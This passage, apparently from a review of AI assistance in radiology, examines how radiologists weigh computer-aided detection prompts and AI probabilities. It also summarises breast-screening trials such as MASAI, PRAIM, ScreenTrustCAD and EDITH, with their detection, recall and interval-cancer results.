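### When dismissing a prompt is reasonable

Bayes' rule shows how much a prompt should change a reader's mind:

odds of cancer afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio.

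The likelihood ratio compares how often the software gives a certain result for women with cancer and for women without it. Suppose 5 in 1,000 women have cancer, and the software places at least one prompt on 90% of cancers and on 70% of normal cases. These rates are illustrative, but the 70% is close to the 64% that Gilbert and colleagues recorded.

| Software's output | Women with cancer | Women without cancer | Chance of cancer |
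|---|---|---|---|
| At least one prompt | 4.5 | 696.5 | 0.64% |
| No prompt | 0.5 | 298.5 | 0.17% |
| All women | 5 | 995 | 0.5% |

A prompt multiplies the odds of cancer by 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.3, while the absence of prompts multiplies them by 0.1 / 0.3, or one third. As in the earlier example with ImageChecker, the reader learns more from the absence of prompts than from a prompt.

Such a weak signal should rarely change a decision. Suppose a reader recalls a woman whenever they think her chance of cancer is at least 3%. A prompt that multiplies the odds by 1.3 would change that decision only if the reader had already put the chance between about 2.3% and 3%.

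But this calculation counts a prompt anywhere in the examination. A prompt on the spot that worried the reader can be much stronger evidence. If the software marks 90% of the cancers a reader is unsure about, but only 20% of the harmless spots, the likelihood ratio is 4.5. A suspicion of 2% should then rise to about 8%, enough for a recall. Readers have good reason to dismiss most prompts quickly, but that habit can lead them to miss a cancer when a prompt marks a spot they already suspected.

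The rarity of cancer also explains less about why radiologists dismissed correct prompts in Nishikawa's test, where 22% of the examinations contained a cancer. They may have kept their habits from ordinary screening, where nearly every prompt is false.

### How badly people estimate the chance of cancer

Few people can calculate in their heads how likely cancer is, given the software's result. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* tested 28 radiologists, three of them mammography specialists, at RSNA's annual meetings in 2018 and 2019. On each of 20 trials, the radiologists saw how common cancer was, the software's detection and false-alarm rates, and whether it had judged a mammogram positive or negative. They did not see the mammogram itself. They then used a slider to estimate how likely cancer was.

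The radiologists overestimated the chance of cancer by an average of 30 percentage points. On some trials the software detected every cancer and had judged the mammogram negative, so the chance of cancer was zero, but the radiologists still gave estimates above zero. How common cancer was did not significantly affect their estimates.

Twenty-five people without medical training overestimated by 37 points. They also chose to recall the woman in 83% of trials with a positive result and 38% of those with a negative one.

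The experiment does not explain why radiologists dismiss correct prompts, because if they overestimate the chance of cancer after a positive result, they should accept too many prompts. In a clinic, they can see the image, and they have learned from experience rather than from a table of rates that most prompts are false. The results suggest that giving readers a product's error rates will not be enough for them to weigh its prompts correctly.

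### Combining an algorithm's probability with one's own

Deep-learning systems can give a probability instead of a bare prompt. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2023) reports an experiment on how 227 professional radiologists responded to such probabilities. The radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 patients at Stanford's hospitals. For each reading, the researchers gave them the patient's clinical history, the AI's probabilities, both or neither.

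The AI was CheXpert, an academic system that was trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays and used only the image. For each condition, the radiologists gave their own probability that the patient had it and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The researchers compared these answers with the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of the conditions have no definitive test.

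The main analysis covered two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart or the centre of the chest. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists on these findings, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.85. Seeing the AI's probabilities moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history did improve accuracy, bringing their estimates 4% closer to the experts' verdict.

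The average combines gains and losses. The radiologists did better with the AI when it gave a condition a very low probability, and worse when it gave a middling one. They also did better with it when they had been unsure themselves, and worse when they had been confident that the condition was absent.

Agarwal and colleagues described how the radiologists changed their minds with a version of Bayes' rule:

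log(odds with AI) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's result) + d × log(radiologist's own odds).

Someone who weighed the AI's result and their own judgement correctly would give each a weight of 1. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI (b) and 0.88 for their own judgement (d), so they relied far too little on the AI. Suppose a radiologist thinks a condition is 20% likely, and the AI then gives a result that is ten times as common in patients who have it. If the two judgements are independent, the probability should rise to 71%. With the estimated weights, it rises to only 35%.

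Giving advice too little weight wastes some of its value but cannot by itself make a reader less accurate. The harm came from a second error, treating the AI's opinion as independent of the reader's when both were based on the same image. Suppose a condition affects 15% of patients. A radiologist sees a hazy patch on an X-ray and estimates a 60% chance of disease, while the AI estimates 30%. Taken alone, the AI's estimate is evidence of disease because it is above 15%. But the radiologist has already taken the patch into account, and 30% may be low for an X-ray with such a patch. If so, the radiologist should lower the 60% estimate, but treating the AI's opinion as independent leads them to raise it.

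To check this explanation, the researchers worked out what ignoring the overlap would do to each reading, then looked at how the radiologists' accuracy had changed:

| Predicted effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Observed change with AI, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Moves in the right direction, and not too far | 25% | 9.5 points closer to the experts |
| Moves in the right direction, but may go too far | 52% | 3.2 points further away |
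| Moves in the wrong direction | 23% | 4.2 points further away |

The gains and losses nearly cancel, which fits the lack of an average benefit.

These results are compatible with the experiments in which wrong or missing prompts misled readers, because a reader can give advice too little weight overall and still follow it when it is wrong. Agarwal's radiologists moved too little towards the AI's assessment when it was right, and they often moved towards it when they should have moved away.

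The size of these errors may be different in screening. The radiologists were diagnosing patients with suspected chest disease. Such disease is far more common among those patients than cancer is among women at screening. The radiologists saw 50 examples of the AI's output beforehand, but the experiment did not test whether longer experience would improve their judgement. It also compared their answers with expert opinion, which can be wrong.

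### Why experience does not predict who benefits

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) used data on 140 radiologists, covering 15 chest conditions. About half of the radiologists (48%) became more accurate with the AI's help, and the researchers tried to find out what distinguished them from the rest.

Error here is the distance between a radiologist's probability and the experts', on a scale of 0 to 100. Without AI, the radiologists' average errors ranged from 6 to 14 points. AI's effect on those averages ranged from a reduction of 1.4 points to an increase of 1.3. The range was much wider for judging whether an X-ray was abnormal, from a reduction of 5.6 points to an increase of 8.9.

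Yu and colleagues found that years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict which readers gained from AI assistance, either separately or together. Readers expected to benefit more, based on all three traits, improved by 0.07 points, while the rest improved by 0.09. If the researchers had correctly identified the half who benefited more, the gap between the two groups would have been 0.8 points.

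Radiologists who did poorly without AI did not reliably gain more from it. Earlier reports that weaker readers benefit most may partly reflect a statistical error. A radiologist who happens to misjudge some cases will probably do better on them next time, with or without AI. If researchers use the same cases to measure both skill and improvement, they will credit the AI with this improvement. Yu and colleagues found a strong link between poor skill and benefit when they measured both on the same cases, but no significant link when they used separate cases. The results do not rule out larger gains for trainees or general physicians, because everyone in the study was a professional radiologist.

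Experience may predict so little partly because using advice well is a different skill from reading images. A reader has to know when their own judgement is likely to be wrong. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), a follow-up by Daniel Martin that Agarwal and colleagues cite, found larger gains among radiologists with more realistic beliefs about their own accuracy.

The AI's accuracy on a given case mattered more than any of the radiologists' traits. When its probability was within 20 points of the experts', the radiologists' error shrank by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, their error grew by 17 points, but this group had only 371 readings, compared with more than 176,000 in the accurate group. Probabilities that were too high did more harm than ones that were too low by the same amount. Yu and colleagues warn that these comparisons do not explain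 how the AI influenced the radiologists, because its errors were also related to the cases' difficulty and to what the radiologists already thought.

### Rejected advice in hospitals and screening

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) used hospital records to follow nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the software's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. Some radiologists still rejected about half, while others accepted nearly all.

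The fall could mean that the radiologists learned when the software was right, or that they checked it less carefully. The number of scans each radiologist read per month also nearly doubled, which could have made it more tempting to agree. Agreement with the software does not show whether the readings were accurate. Patient mortality did not change, but it is a crude measure of whether radiologists missed clots or treated patients who had none.

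A Swedish screening trial, ScreenTrustCAD, allows a direct comparison between advice from AI and advice from people. Two radiologists and a deep-learning system, Lunit, each assessed the mammograms of 54,991 women. If any of the three found an examination suspicious, a panel of radiologists decided whether to recall the woman. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the results by who had raised the suspicion:

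| Who found the examination suspicious | Share the panel recalled | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| One radiologist and AI | 38.6% | 25% |
| Both radiologists and AI | 82.6% | 34.2% |

In *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*, Murphy interprets this as a sign that radiologists trust one another more than they trust AI. The number of cancers is stronger evidence for this than the high share of cancers among recalled women, which a stricter panel would also produce by recalling only the most obvious cases. Out of 1,000 examinations that only the AI found suspicious, the panel recalled 46 women, of whom about 10 had cancer. Out of 1,000 that only one radiologist found suspicious, it recalled 142, of whom about five had cancer.

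The examinations that only the AI had selected therefore yielded twice as many cancers from a third as many recalls. The panel may have dismissed the rest too quickly, or it may have judged them correctly, if most of the examinations the AI selected showed either clear cancers or obvious false alarms. To help settle this, the researchers planned to count the cancers that later appeared among the women the panel had not recalled.

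### Divide the cases or train the readers?

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists and AI should mostly divide cases between them, with the AI deciding those it is confident about and radiologists reading the others, usually without seeing the AI's probability. They calculated the best division for cloudy areas in the lungs, assuming that a radiologist costs $10 per case and the AI costs nothing. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case alone. If the cost is high enough, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, mostly without AI.

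The argument for withholding the AI's opinion holds only if readers keep combining it badly with their own judgment. In the same calculation, a reader who weighed the evidence correctly would work with the AI on many more cases. If training could produce such readers, withholding the AI's opinion from them would waste information.

A later experiment supports dividing cases between the AI and people, but not hiding the AI's opinion. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) studied people checking facts online. The best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and show people its prediction on the rest, though showing the prediction added almost no benefit beyond that of automation. People gave the AI too little weight mainly because they overestimated their own accuracy, not because they distrusted the AI. They also made less effort when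 the AI was confident. If radiologists behave similarly, telling them how accurate the AI is would address the smaller part of the problem, and Martin's finding also suggests working on how they judge their own accuracy.

Dividing cases between the AI and readers has its own risks. If the AI is confident but wrong on a case it decides alone, no reader will catch the mistake. Readers who receive only the cases the AI found difficult may also start to expect disease and read them differently, a possibility that Agarwal's analysis leaves out. AuntMinnieEurope's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* reports that, in a test on archived Dutch mammograms, dividing cases this way led to nearly the same recall and detection rates as double reading.

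Nishikawa wanted CAD to show how likely a finding was to be cancer, and the 2022 study recommended both training readers and displaying a probability. That probability is useful only if it is well calibrated, so that, for example, about 10 in 100 findings with a score of 10% turn out to be cancer.

There is some evidence that readers respond to how strongly a prompt signals suspicion. ImageChecker drew larger prompts for more suspicious findings, and Gilbert and colleagues found that readers recalled 94% of cancers with a large, correctly placed mass prompt and 71% of those with a small one. Some of the difference may be because the masses with large prompts were themselves larger or more obvious. Readers also recalled more healthy women when a mass prompt was large (10%) than when it was small (5%).

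There is less evidence that training helps. In an experiment with chest X-rays, readers who received individual feedback after each set of images did not get better at telling correct prompts from false ones. The feedback was short-term, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of months of practice with known outcomes.

Even when an AI's probability of disease is perfectly calibrated, it is hard for readers to judge how much of the evidence behind it they have already taken into account. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) treats this overlap as central to whether advice helps or harms people who assume it is independent of what they know. The radiologists in Agarwal's study mistakenly made this assumption even though they had probabilities and examples to learn from.

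Radiologists could instead record a probability before seeing the AI's, and a formula could combine the two, weighting each according to past results. In Agarwal's data, a statistical model that combined them this way reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. The researchers caution that radiologists who knew about the formula might exaggerate their probabilities to get the decision they wanted.

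## Trials of deep-learning systems in breast screening

Agarwal and colleagues proposed leaving some cases to the AI alone. Swedish researchers had already begun testing a more limited role for AI in screening, in which a radiologist reads every mammogram and the AI's score determines whether a second radiologist reads it too. Their trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening.

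### How MASAI divided the reading

Kristina Lång's team at Lund University recruited women at four screening sites in southwest Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The image archive randomly assigned each new mammogram to a control group or an AI group. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the control group without AI. In the AI group, a commercial deep-learning system called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, on a scale meant to place about a tenth of examinations at each score.

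| Score | Intended share of examinations | Readers | Prompts available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 (low risk) | 70% | One | No |
| 8–9 (intermediate risk) | 20% | One | Yes |
| 10 (high risk) | 10% | Two | Yes |

In MASAI, radiologists could see the score in the worklist and on the screen as they read. The researchers told them to recall every woman in the top 1% of scores unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. The trial used sequential reading for the prompts, which stayed hidden until the radiologist turned them on at the end of the reading. Each prompt had its own score, from 1 to 98. In both groups, a radiologist could refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting of two radiologists.

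Hernström and colleagues showed readers the risk scores in the hope of creating a "beneficial bias", in which readers recall fewer healthy women when they know the risk is low and miss fewer cancers when they know it is high. In MASAI, they encouraged readers to take some reassurance from a low score, whereas the instructions for first-generation CAD had forbidden readers to take any from a lack of prompts.

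Sixteen radiologists read the examinations, and 11 of them read more than 5,000 a year. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's examinations to read, so they always knew whether they were working with AI.

### More cancers from fewer readings

The researchers randomised 105,934 women and analysed the results of all but 19.

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
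| Cancers detected | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Recalls | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| False recalls | 772 | 765 |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group of the MASAI trial detected 29% more cancers (95% interval 9 to 51%) with 44% fewer readings. They found 76 more cancers and made seven more false recalls. In the four sequential studies of first-generation CAD, each extra cancer came with about 26 false recalls. The true increase in false recalls in MASAI could be as high as 11%, which would still be only about one false recall for each extra cancer.

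The 44% reduction was in the number of readings. Reading time probably fell by less, because the low-risk examinations that lost their second reader were mostly quick to read, and the examinations most likely to need time still had two readers.

An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women had shown a smaller gain. According to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, radiologists had found 244 cancers with AI and 203 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among the remaining 26,000 or so women, they therefore found about 94 cancers with AI and 59 without, a gain of about 60%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists had learned to work with the system and perhaps trusted it more after seeing recalled women turn out to have cancer. With so few cancers, chance could also explain the rise.

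The radiologists were instructed to recall every woman in the software's top band except the obvious false alarms, but they recalled women after only 38.9% of the 655 examinations in that band. Whether they were right not to recall the other 400 depends on how many of those women later developed cancer.

### Cancers that appeared between screens

As the registry studies showed, a higher detection rate does not prove that women benefit. MASAI's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which took two more years to measure. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

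This result met the trial's test of non-inferiority. The researchers had decided in advance that AI would pass if the confidence interval excluded an increase of 20% or more, and its upper limit was 18%. The interval also includes no change and a fall of 35%. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, ranging from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

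Publicity about the MASAI trial claimed more than its results established. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", with 82 interval cancers in the AI group against 93 in the control group. Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* described a 12% reduction. The counts were accurate, but a difference of 11 cancers could easily arise by chance (p = 0.41). To have a good chance of confirming a true reduction of 12%, a trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group, about 11 times as many as MASAI had.

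The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), larger than 20 millimetres (38 against 48) or of subtypes with a poorer outlook (43 against 59). Each difference is small enough to be due to chance, and the categories overlap, so one tumour can count in all three.

Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI, at 80.5% (338 of 420 cancers), than without it, at 73.8% (262 of 355). Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Among women with extremely dense breasts, whose cancers are harder to see, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60% without it, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

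By the end of follow-up, doctors had diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group, although random allocation should have put nearly the same number in each. Chance may account for some of the 65 extra cancers. The rest must be cancers that AI helped radiologists find before the next screen would have, or cancers that would never have caused harm. If AI had only helped radiologists find the 11 cancers by which the interval counts differ, sensitivity would have been 273 out of 355, or 76.9%. About half of the gain in sensitivity therefore comes from cancers that did not surface within two years in the control group.

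The next round of screening should help to show whether radiologists found those cancers early. If they did, fewer cancers should turn up in the AI group than in the control group.

### ScreenTrustCAD and AI as an independent reader

In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, two radiologists and an AI assessed the same mammograms, so the researchers could compare different pairs of readers without randomising women. One radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers and two radiologists found 250, a ratio of 1.04 (interval 1.00 to 1.09). A panel recalled few women on the AI's suspicion alone, and *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that the recall rate was 4% lower for one radiologist plus AI than for two radiologists. AI alone was also non-inferior to two radiologists in the number of cancers found, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence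 in Screening Mammography*.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that the radiologists did not see the AI's results during their own readings. The study therefore shows what AI adds as an independent reader when the cases it flags go to a panel, but not how radiologists read when they can see the AI's results.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* used archived mammograms from 50,000 British women and had 22 readers arbitrate 8,732 cases. With AI as the second reader, sensitivity and specificity after arbitration were non-inferior to those of two human readers. The arbitrators removed many of the AI's false recalls, but they also rejected its recall of some women whose cancers appeared between screens or at the next one.

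### PRAIM: a count of what the alerts found

The largest study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. All the sites used double reading. For each examination, a radiologist could choose an ordinary viewer or one with a deep-learning system called Vara. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used the AI viewer.

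Vara labelled about 57% of examinations as normal in the worklist and gave no advice on most of the others. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it had a "safety net". If the radiologist judged one of these normal, the software displayed an alert and a prompt on the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to confirm or change the decision.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports a detection rate of 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8%). The recall rate did not differ significantly, at 3.7% with AI and 3.8% without it.

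These figures depend on a statistical adjustment. Some radiologists used the AI viewer only for examinations labelled normal, which shifted cancers into the comparison group, so the researchers had to abandon their original analysis and reweight the data by reader and AI label. Before reweighting, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, and the recall rates were 4.5% and 3.8%. The researchers checked the method on a comparison in which AI could have had no effect and found a difference of only 0.8%, though the interval ran from −10% to +12%.

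The safety net provides more direct evidence about prompts. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their decision after 1,077 of them. These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, which is one cancer for every 11 alerts and fewer than two false recalls for each cancer. Lehman and colleagues had estimated that first-generation CAD produced 2,000 to 4,000 false prompts for each extra cancer found.

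Some of the 204 cancers would probably have been found without the alerts, although the researchers believe that all of them would have been missed. Two radiologists read every examination, and an alert meant only that one of them had judged it normal, so the other might have caught the cancer. The radiologists also rejected 1,156 alerts, and follow-up will show how many of those women had cancer.

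PRAIM's data also allow a rough check of whether the normal label caused harm. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations that the software labelled normal, or 0.13 per 1,000. In the comparison group, where readers did not use the AI viewer, they found 25 among 107,164 such examinations, or 0.23 per 1,000. Readers would produce such a gap if they trusted the label and looked less carefully, but the difference is of borderline statistical significance, and the two groups had different mixes of sites and readers. If the label caused the whole gap, it led to about 16 missed cancers, far fewer than the 204 found after alerts.

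### Smaller and before-and-after studies

AI-STREAM, a study in South Korea's national programme, is especially relevant to countries where one radiologist reads each mammogram. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports detection rates in the study of 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without it, an increase of 13.8%, with no significant change in recalls.

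*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that after Denmark introduced AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 and false recalls fell from 2.4% to 1.6% of women. Readers' workload also fell by a third. As in the before-and-after studies of first-generation CAD, other changes over the same period may explain part of the difference.

*Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2023) covers a year of screening in Córdoba, Spain, in which both readers had AI support. There was no triage, so AI saved no readings. Hernström and colleagues report that, among the women who had ordinary mammograms, cancer detection was 8.1 per 1,000 and the recall rate was 6.6%, compared with 5.7 per 1,000 and 6.2% among similar women screened earlier.

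| Study | How it compared reading with and without AI | Cancers detected with AI | Recalls with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Randomised groups | +29% | +8%, not significant |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Same mammograms, one radiologist plus AI against two radiologists | +4% | −4% |
| PRAIM | Readers' choice, adjusted | +18% | −2.5%, not significant |
| AI-STREAM | Prospective cohort, single reading | +14% | No significant change |
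| Denmark | Before and after | +17% | −20.5% |

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM into an average gain of 13%, with an interval from a 17% loss to a 55% gain, but advises against using the figure because the studies tested different uses of AI. AI replaced a reader in one study, supported a reader in another, and did some of both in MASAI.

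### Giving the score more to decide

In a later study in Córdoba, AI cleared low-risk examinations without a radiologist seeing them. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists read only about a third of the examinations. Cancer detection rose by 15%, but so did recalls.

The PRAIM researchers calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations labelled normal. Detection would have risen by 16.7% instead of 17.6%, and recalls would have been 15% lower than without AI. Screening would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found despite the label. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of archived three-dimensional mammograms, which estimated that triage could cut human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers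 detected by screening.

AI scores can also be used to select women for a different test. In the Swedish ScreenTrustMRI trial, researchers approached women whose AI scores were in the top 6.9% but whose mammograms had been cleared by radiologists. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* reports that half of those who agreed to take part, chosen at random, had an MRI scan. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports results from December 2026, in which "early detection failure" was less than a fifth as common among women who had the scan. Because both groups had high scores, the trial measured the benefit of MRI for such women but did not test whether AI scores select women better than other measures of risk.

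### What has changed since first-generation CAD

The newer software is more accurate. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a system that, working alone, outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists. In a test on 115,973 British mammograms, Google's system had a sensitivity of 54.1% and a specificity of 94.3%, compared with 43.7% and 95.2% for the first reader (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*). Both sensitivities are low because follow-up lasted 39 months.

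More accurate systems can show fewer prompts. ImageChecker placed prompts on most normal examinations, whereas MASAI's readers could see them only on examinations that scored 8 or more, and PRAIM's safety net applied to 1.5% of examinations. If one prompt in 11 is correct, each is worth checking carefully, and readers have less reason to dismiss prompts out of habit.

First-generation CAD added to US readers' work, whereas MASAI used the software's score to remove second readings where they were least likely to help. The programme could therefore save time even if the prompts had no effect.

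MASAI also used a tougher comparison than the US registry studies, which had compared CAD with a single unaided reader. Radiologists in MASAI's AI group had to match double reading, which single readers using first-generation CAD had equalled but not beaten in CADET II.

### Prompts, scores and the number of readers

MASAI tested several changes to breast screening together. In the AI group, most examinations had fewer readers than in the control group, and readers saw AI scores, received prompts on some examinations and were instructed to recall women with the highest scores. The trial shows that these changes together worked better than double reading, but it did not measure how much each one contributed.

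The extra cancers could have come mainly from prompts on tumours that readers had overlooked, or from the scores, if readers searched harder when they saw a 10. Reducing most examinations to one reader may have led readers to miss some cancers, a loss that the other changes more than made up for. Or it may have made radiologists more careful because they knew that no colleague would check their work. Separating these effects would require additional groups, such as one with the same triage and scores but no prompts.

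*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of 13 publications, sorts the uses of AI into second reader, triage and image annotation. Cancer detection rose by 4% in ScreenTrustCAD, which used AI as an independent reader, and by 29% with the MASAI package. Hernström and colleagues think that giving radiologists the AI's information while they read may explain part of this gap. But the two studies also used different software and thresholds, so comparing them provides only limited evidence for that explanation.

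The same problem applies to automation bias. Dratsch's experiment had found that even very experienced radiologists often followed wrong suggestions, and a reader who saw a low score in MASAI had no second reader to correct an error. The results show that such errors did not outweigh the benefits overall, but they do not show how many occurred. One possible sign of these errors is the lower detection of invasive lobular cancer, which is often subtle on mammograms. It was the main exception to the rise in detection, with 31 cases in the AI group and 40 in the control group. Chance could explain the difference, and an earlier study of archived images found no tendency for these cancers to receive low scores.

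### Extra DCIS and the risk of overdiagnosis

Overdiagnosis means detecting a cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death, so the woman has treatment she did not need. It is a particular concern with DCIS, the only kind of cancer that radiologists in Lehman's study found significantly more often with CAD.

In both large studies of deep-learning systems, radiologists found more ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) when they used AI. In MASAI, they detected 64 cases with AI and 43 without. Of the 21 extra cases, 12 were high grade, nine were intermediate and none were low grade, the grade least likely to progress. In PRAIM, DCIS detection rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women and accounted for more than half of the extra cancers. The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was not statistically significant.

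Invasive cancers can also grow slowly. In MASAI, 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade, which complicates the researchers' conclusion that AI helps find clinically relevant cancers. But radiologists using AI also found more triple-negative cancers, an aggressive subtype (16, compared with 6 without AI), and most of the extra small tumours measured 11 to 20 millimetres, a size that suggests many would have become harmful.

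Sensitivity is a poor guide to how many of the extra in situ cancers found with AI in the MASAI trial mattered. Radiologists detected about 50% more in situ cancers with AI, but the published counts imply seven interval cancers in situ in the AI group and four in the control group, so sensitivity for in situ cancer was about 91% with AI and 92% without it. Missed ductal carcinoma in situ rarely causes symptoms before the next screen, so it is seldom counted as an interval cancer. Only later screening rounds, and eventually deaths from breast cancer, can show how many of the extra cases mattered.

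### Countries with one reader

MASAI's results do not transfer directly to the United States, where most mammograms already have a single reader, so there is no second reading to eliminate. The trial also did not compare a single radiologist using AI with one working without it. Swedish radiologists recalled only about 2% of women, while those in Lehman's study recalled about 9%, so the effect on US false recalls could be quite different.

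AI-STREAM suggests that AI helps when a single radiologist reads each mammogram, but its 13.8% gain in cancer detection is within the range that prospective studies reported for first-generation CAD before registry studies found no improvement. Better software makes a repeat of that disappointment less likely, though AI-STREAM was not a randomised trial.

A US trial called PRISM addresses the gap. It will randomly assign hundreds of thousands of mammograms to be read by a radiologist alone or with the AI software Transpara, at seven academic centres and their associated clinics (UCLA Health, *UCLA to lead $16 million national study on artificial intelligence*). Its leaders include Joann Elmore, who warned in 2004 about going from tests of CAD on enriched case sets to screening in practice. Another leader, Hannah Milch, cites the rapid adoption of CAD in the early 2000s as a reason for testing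 AI in practice (UCLA Health).

PRISM keeps the number of readers the same in both groups, so it can measure the combined effect of the AI's advice separately from triage. Because the trial randomises mammograms rather than clinics, the same radiologists can read in both groups. This removes differences in skill, although habits that radiologists form with AI may carry over to the mammograms they read without it.

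### The British trial

The largest trial, EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), began recruiting in Cambridge on 23 November 2026, according to NDTV's *Can AI Detect Breast Cancer Earlier?*. Fiona Gilbert, who ran CADET II, leads it with Sian Taylor-Phillips of the University of Warwick. NHS England expects nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites to take part over three years, according to its *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. The trial had been due to start in April 2025, according to the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin*.

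The EDITH trial compares two uses of AI with each other and with current practice, according to its ISRCTN registry entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*. AI replaces the second reader in one group and triages the examinations in another, while a third group has ordinary double reading. At least one specialist will still look at every mammogram.

The University of Warwick's *EDITH* gives a target of 660,000 women. If its three groups are equal in size, each will have about 220,000, four times as many as each group in MASAI. The larger groups should make the estimate much more precise, as should the three-year gap between British screens, which will produce more interval cancers to count. But if recruitment takes three years, a full count of these cancers cannot be ready before about 2032.

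### Software that changes after a trial

Transpara has been updated since the MASAI trial, which used version 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%. Because MASAI sent mammograms with the highest score to two readers and the rest to one, more of these cancers would be read twice. For interval cancers, which readers had missed or which were not yet visible at screening, the share was almost the same with both versions (44.5% and 45.0%), so more than half would still go to one reader.

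An update can therefore make the software better at detecting cancers that readers already find, without helping much with those they miss. It can also change how readers behave, since those who have learned when to trust one version may misjudge the next. PRAIM treated model updates as a normal part of using AI and allowed three during the study, so its results average over several versions.

The same version can also perform differently in a new place. In MASAI, only 7.2% of examinations received a score of 10, although the scale was designed to give that score to about 10%. When researchers installed Google's system at 12 British sites to test it in practice, they had to recalibrate the thresholds because its scores had shifted from those on the archived images. In a programme that uses triage, such a shift changes how many women's mammograms get a second reader, even if nobody intended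 the change. EDITH will test five AI systems and compare results by manufacturer, which may show how much the choice of product matters.

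## Tests of how to show advice and organise human review

A screening programme that has chosen its software must still decide when readers see the advice, what form it takes and who settles disagreements. The MASAI trial tested one full set of these choices. Experiments that change one feature at a time are much smaller, and many had students as readers instead of radiologists.

### Prompts at once, on request or after a first look

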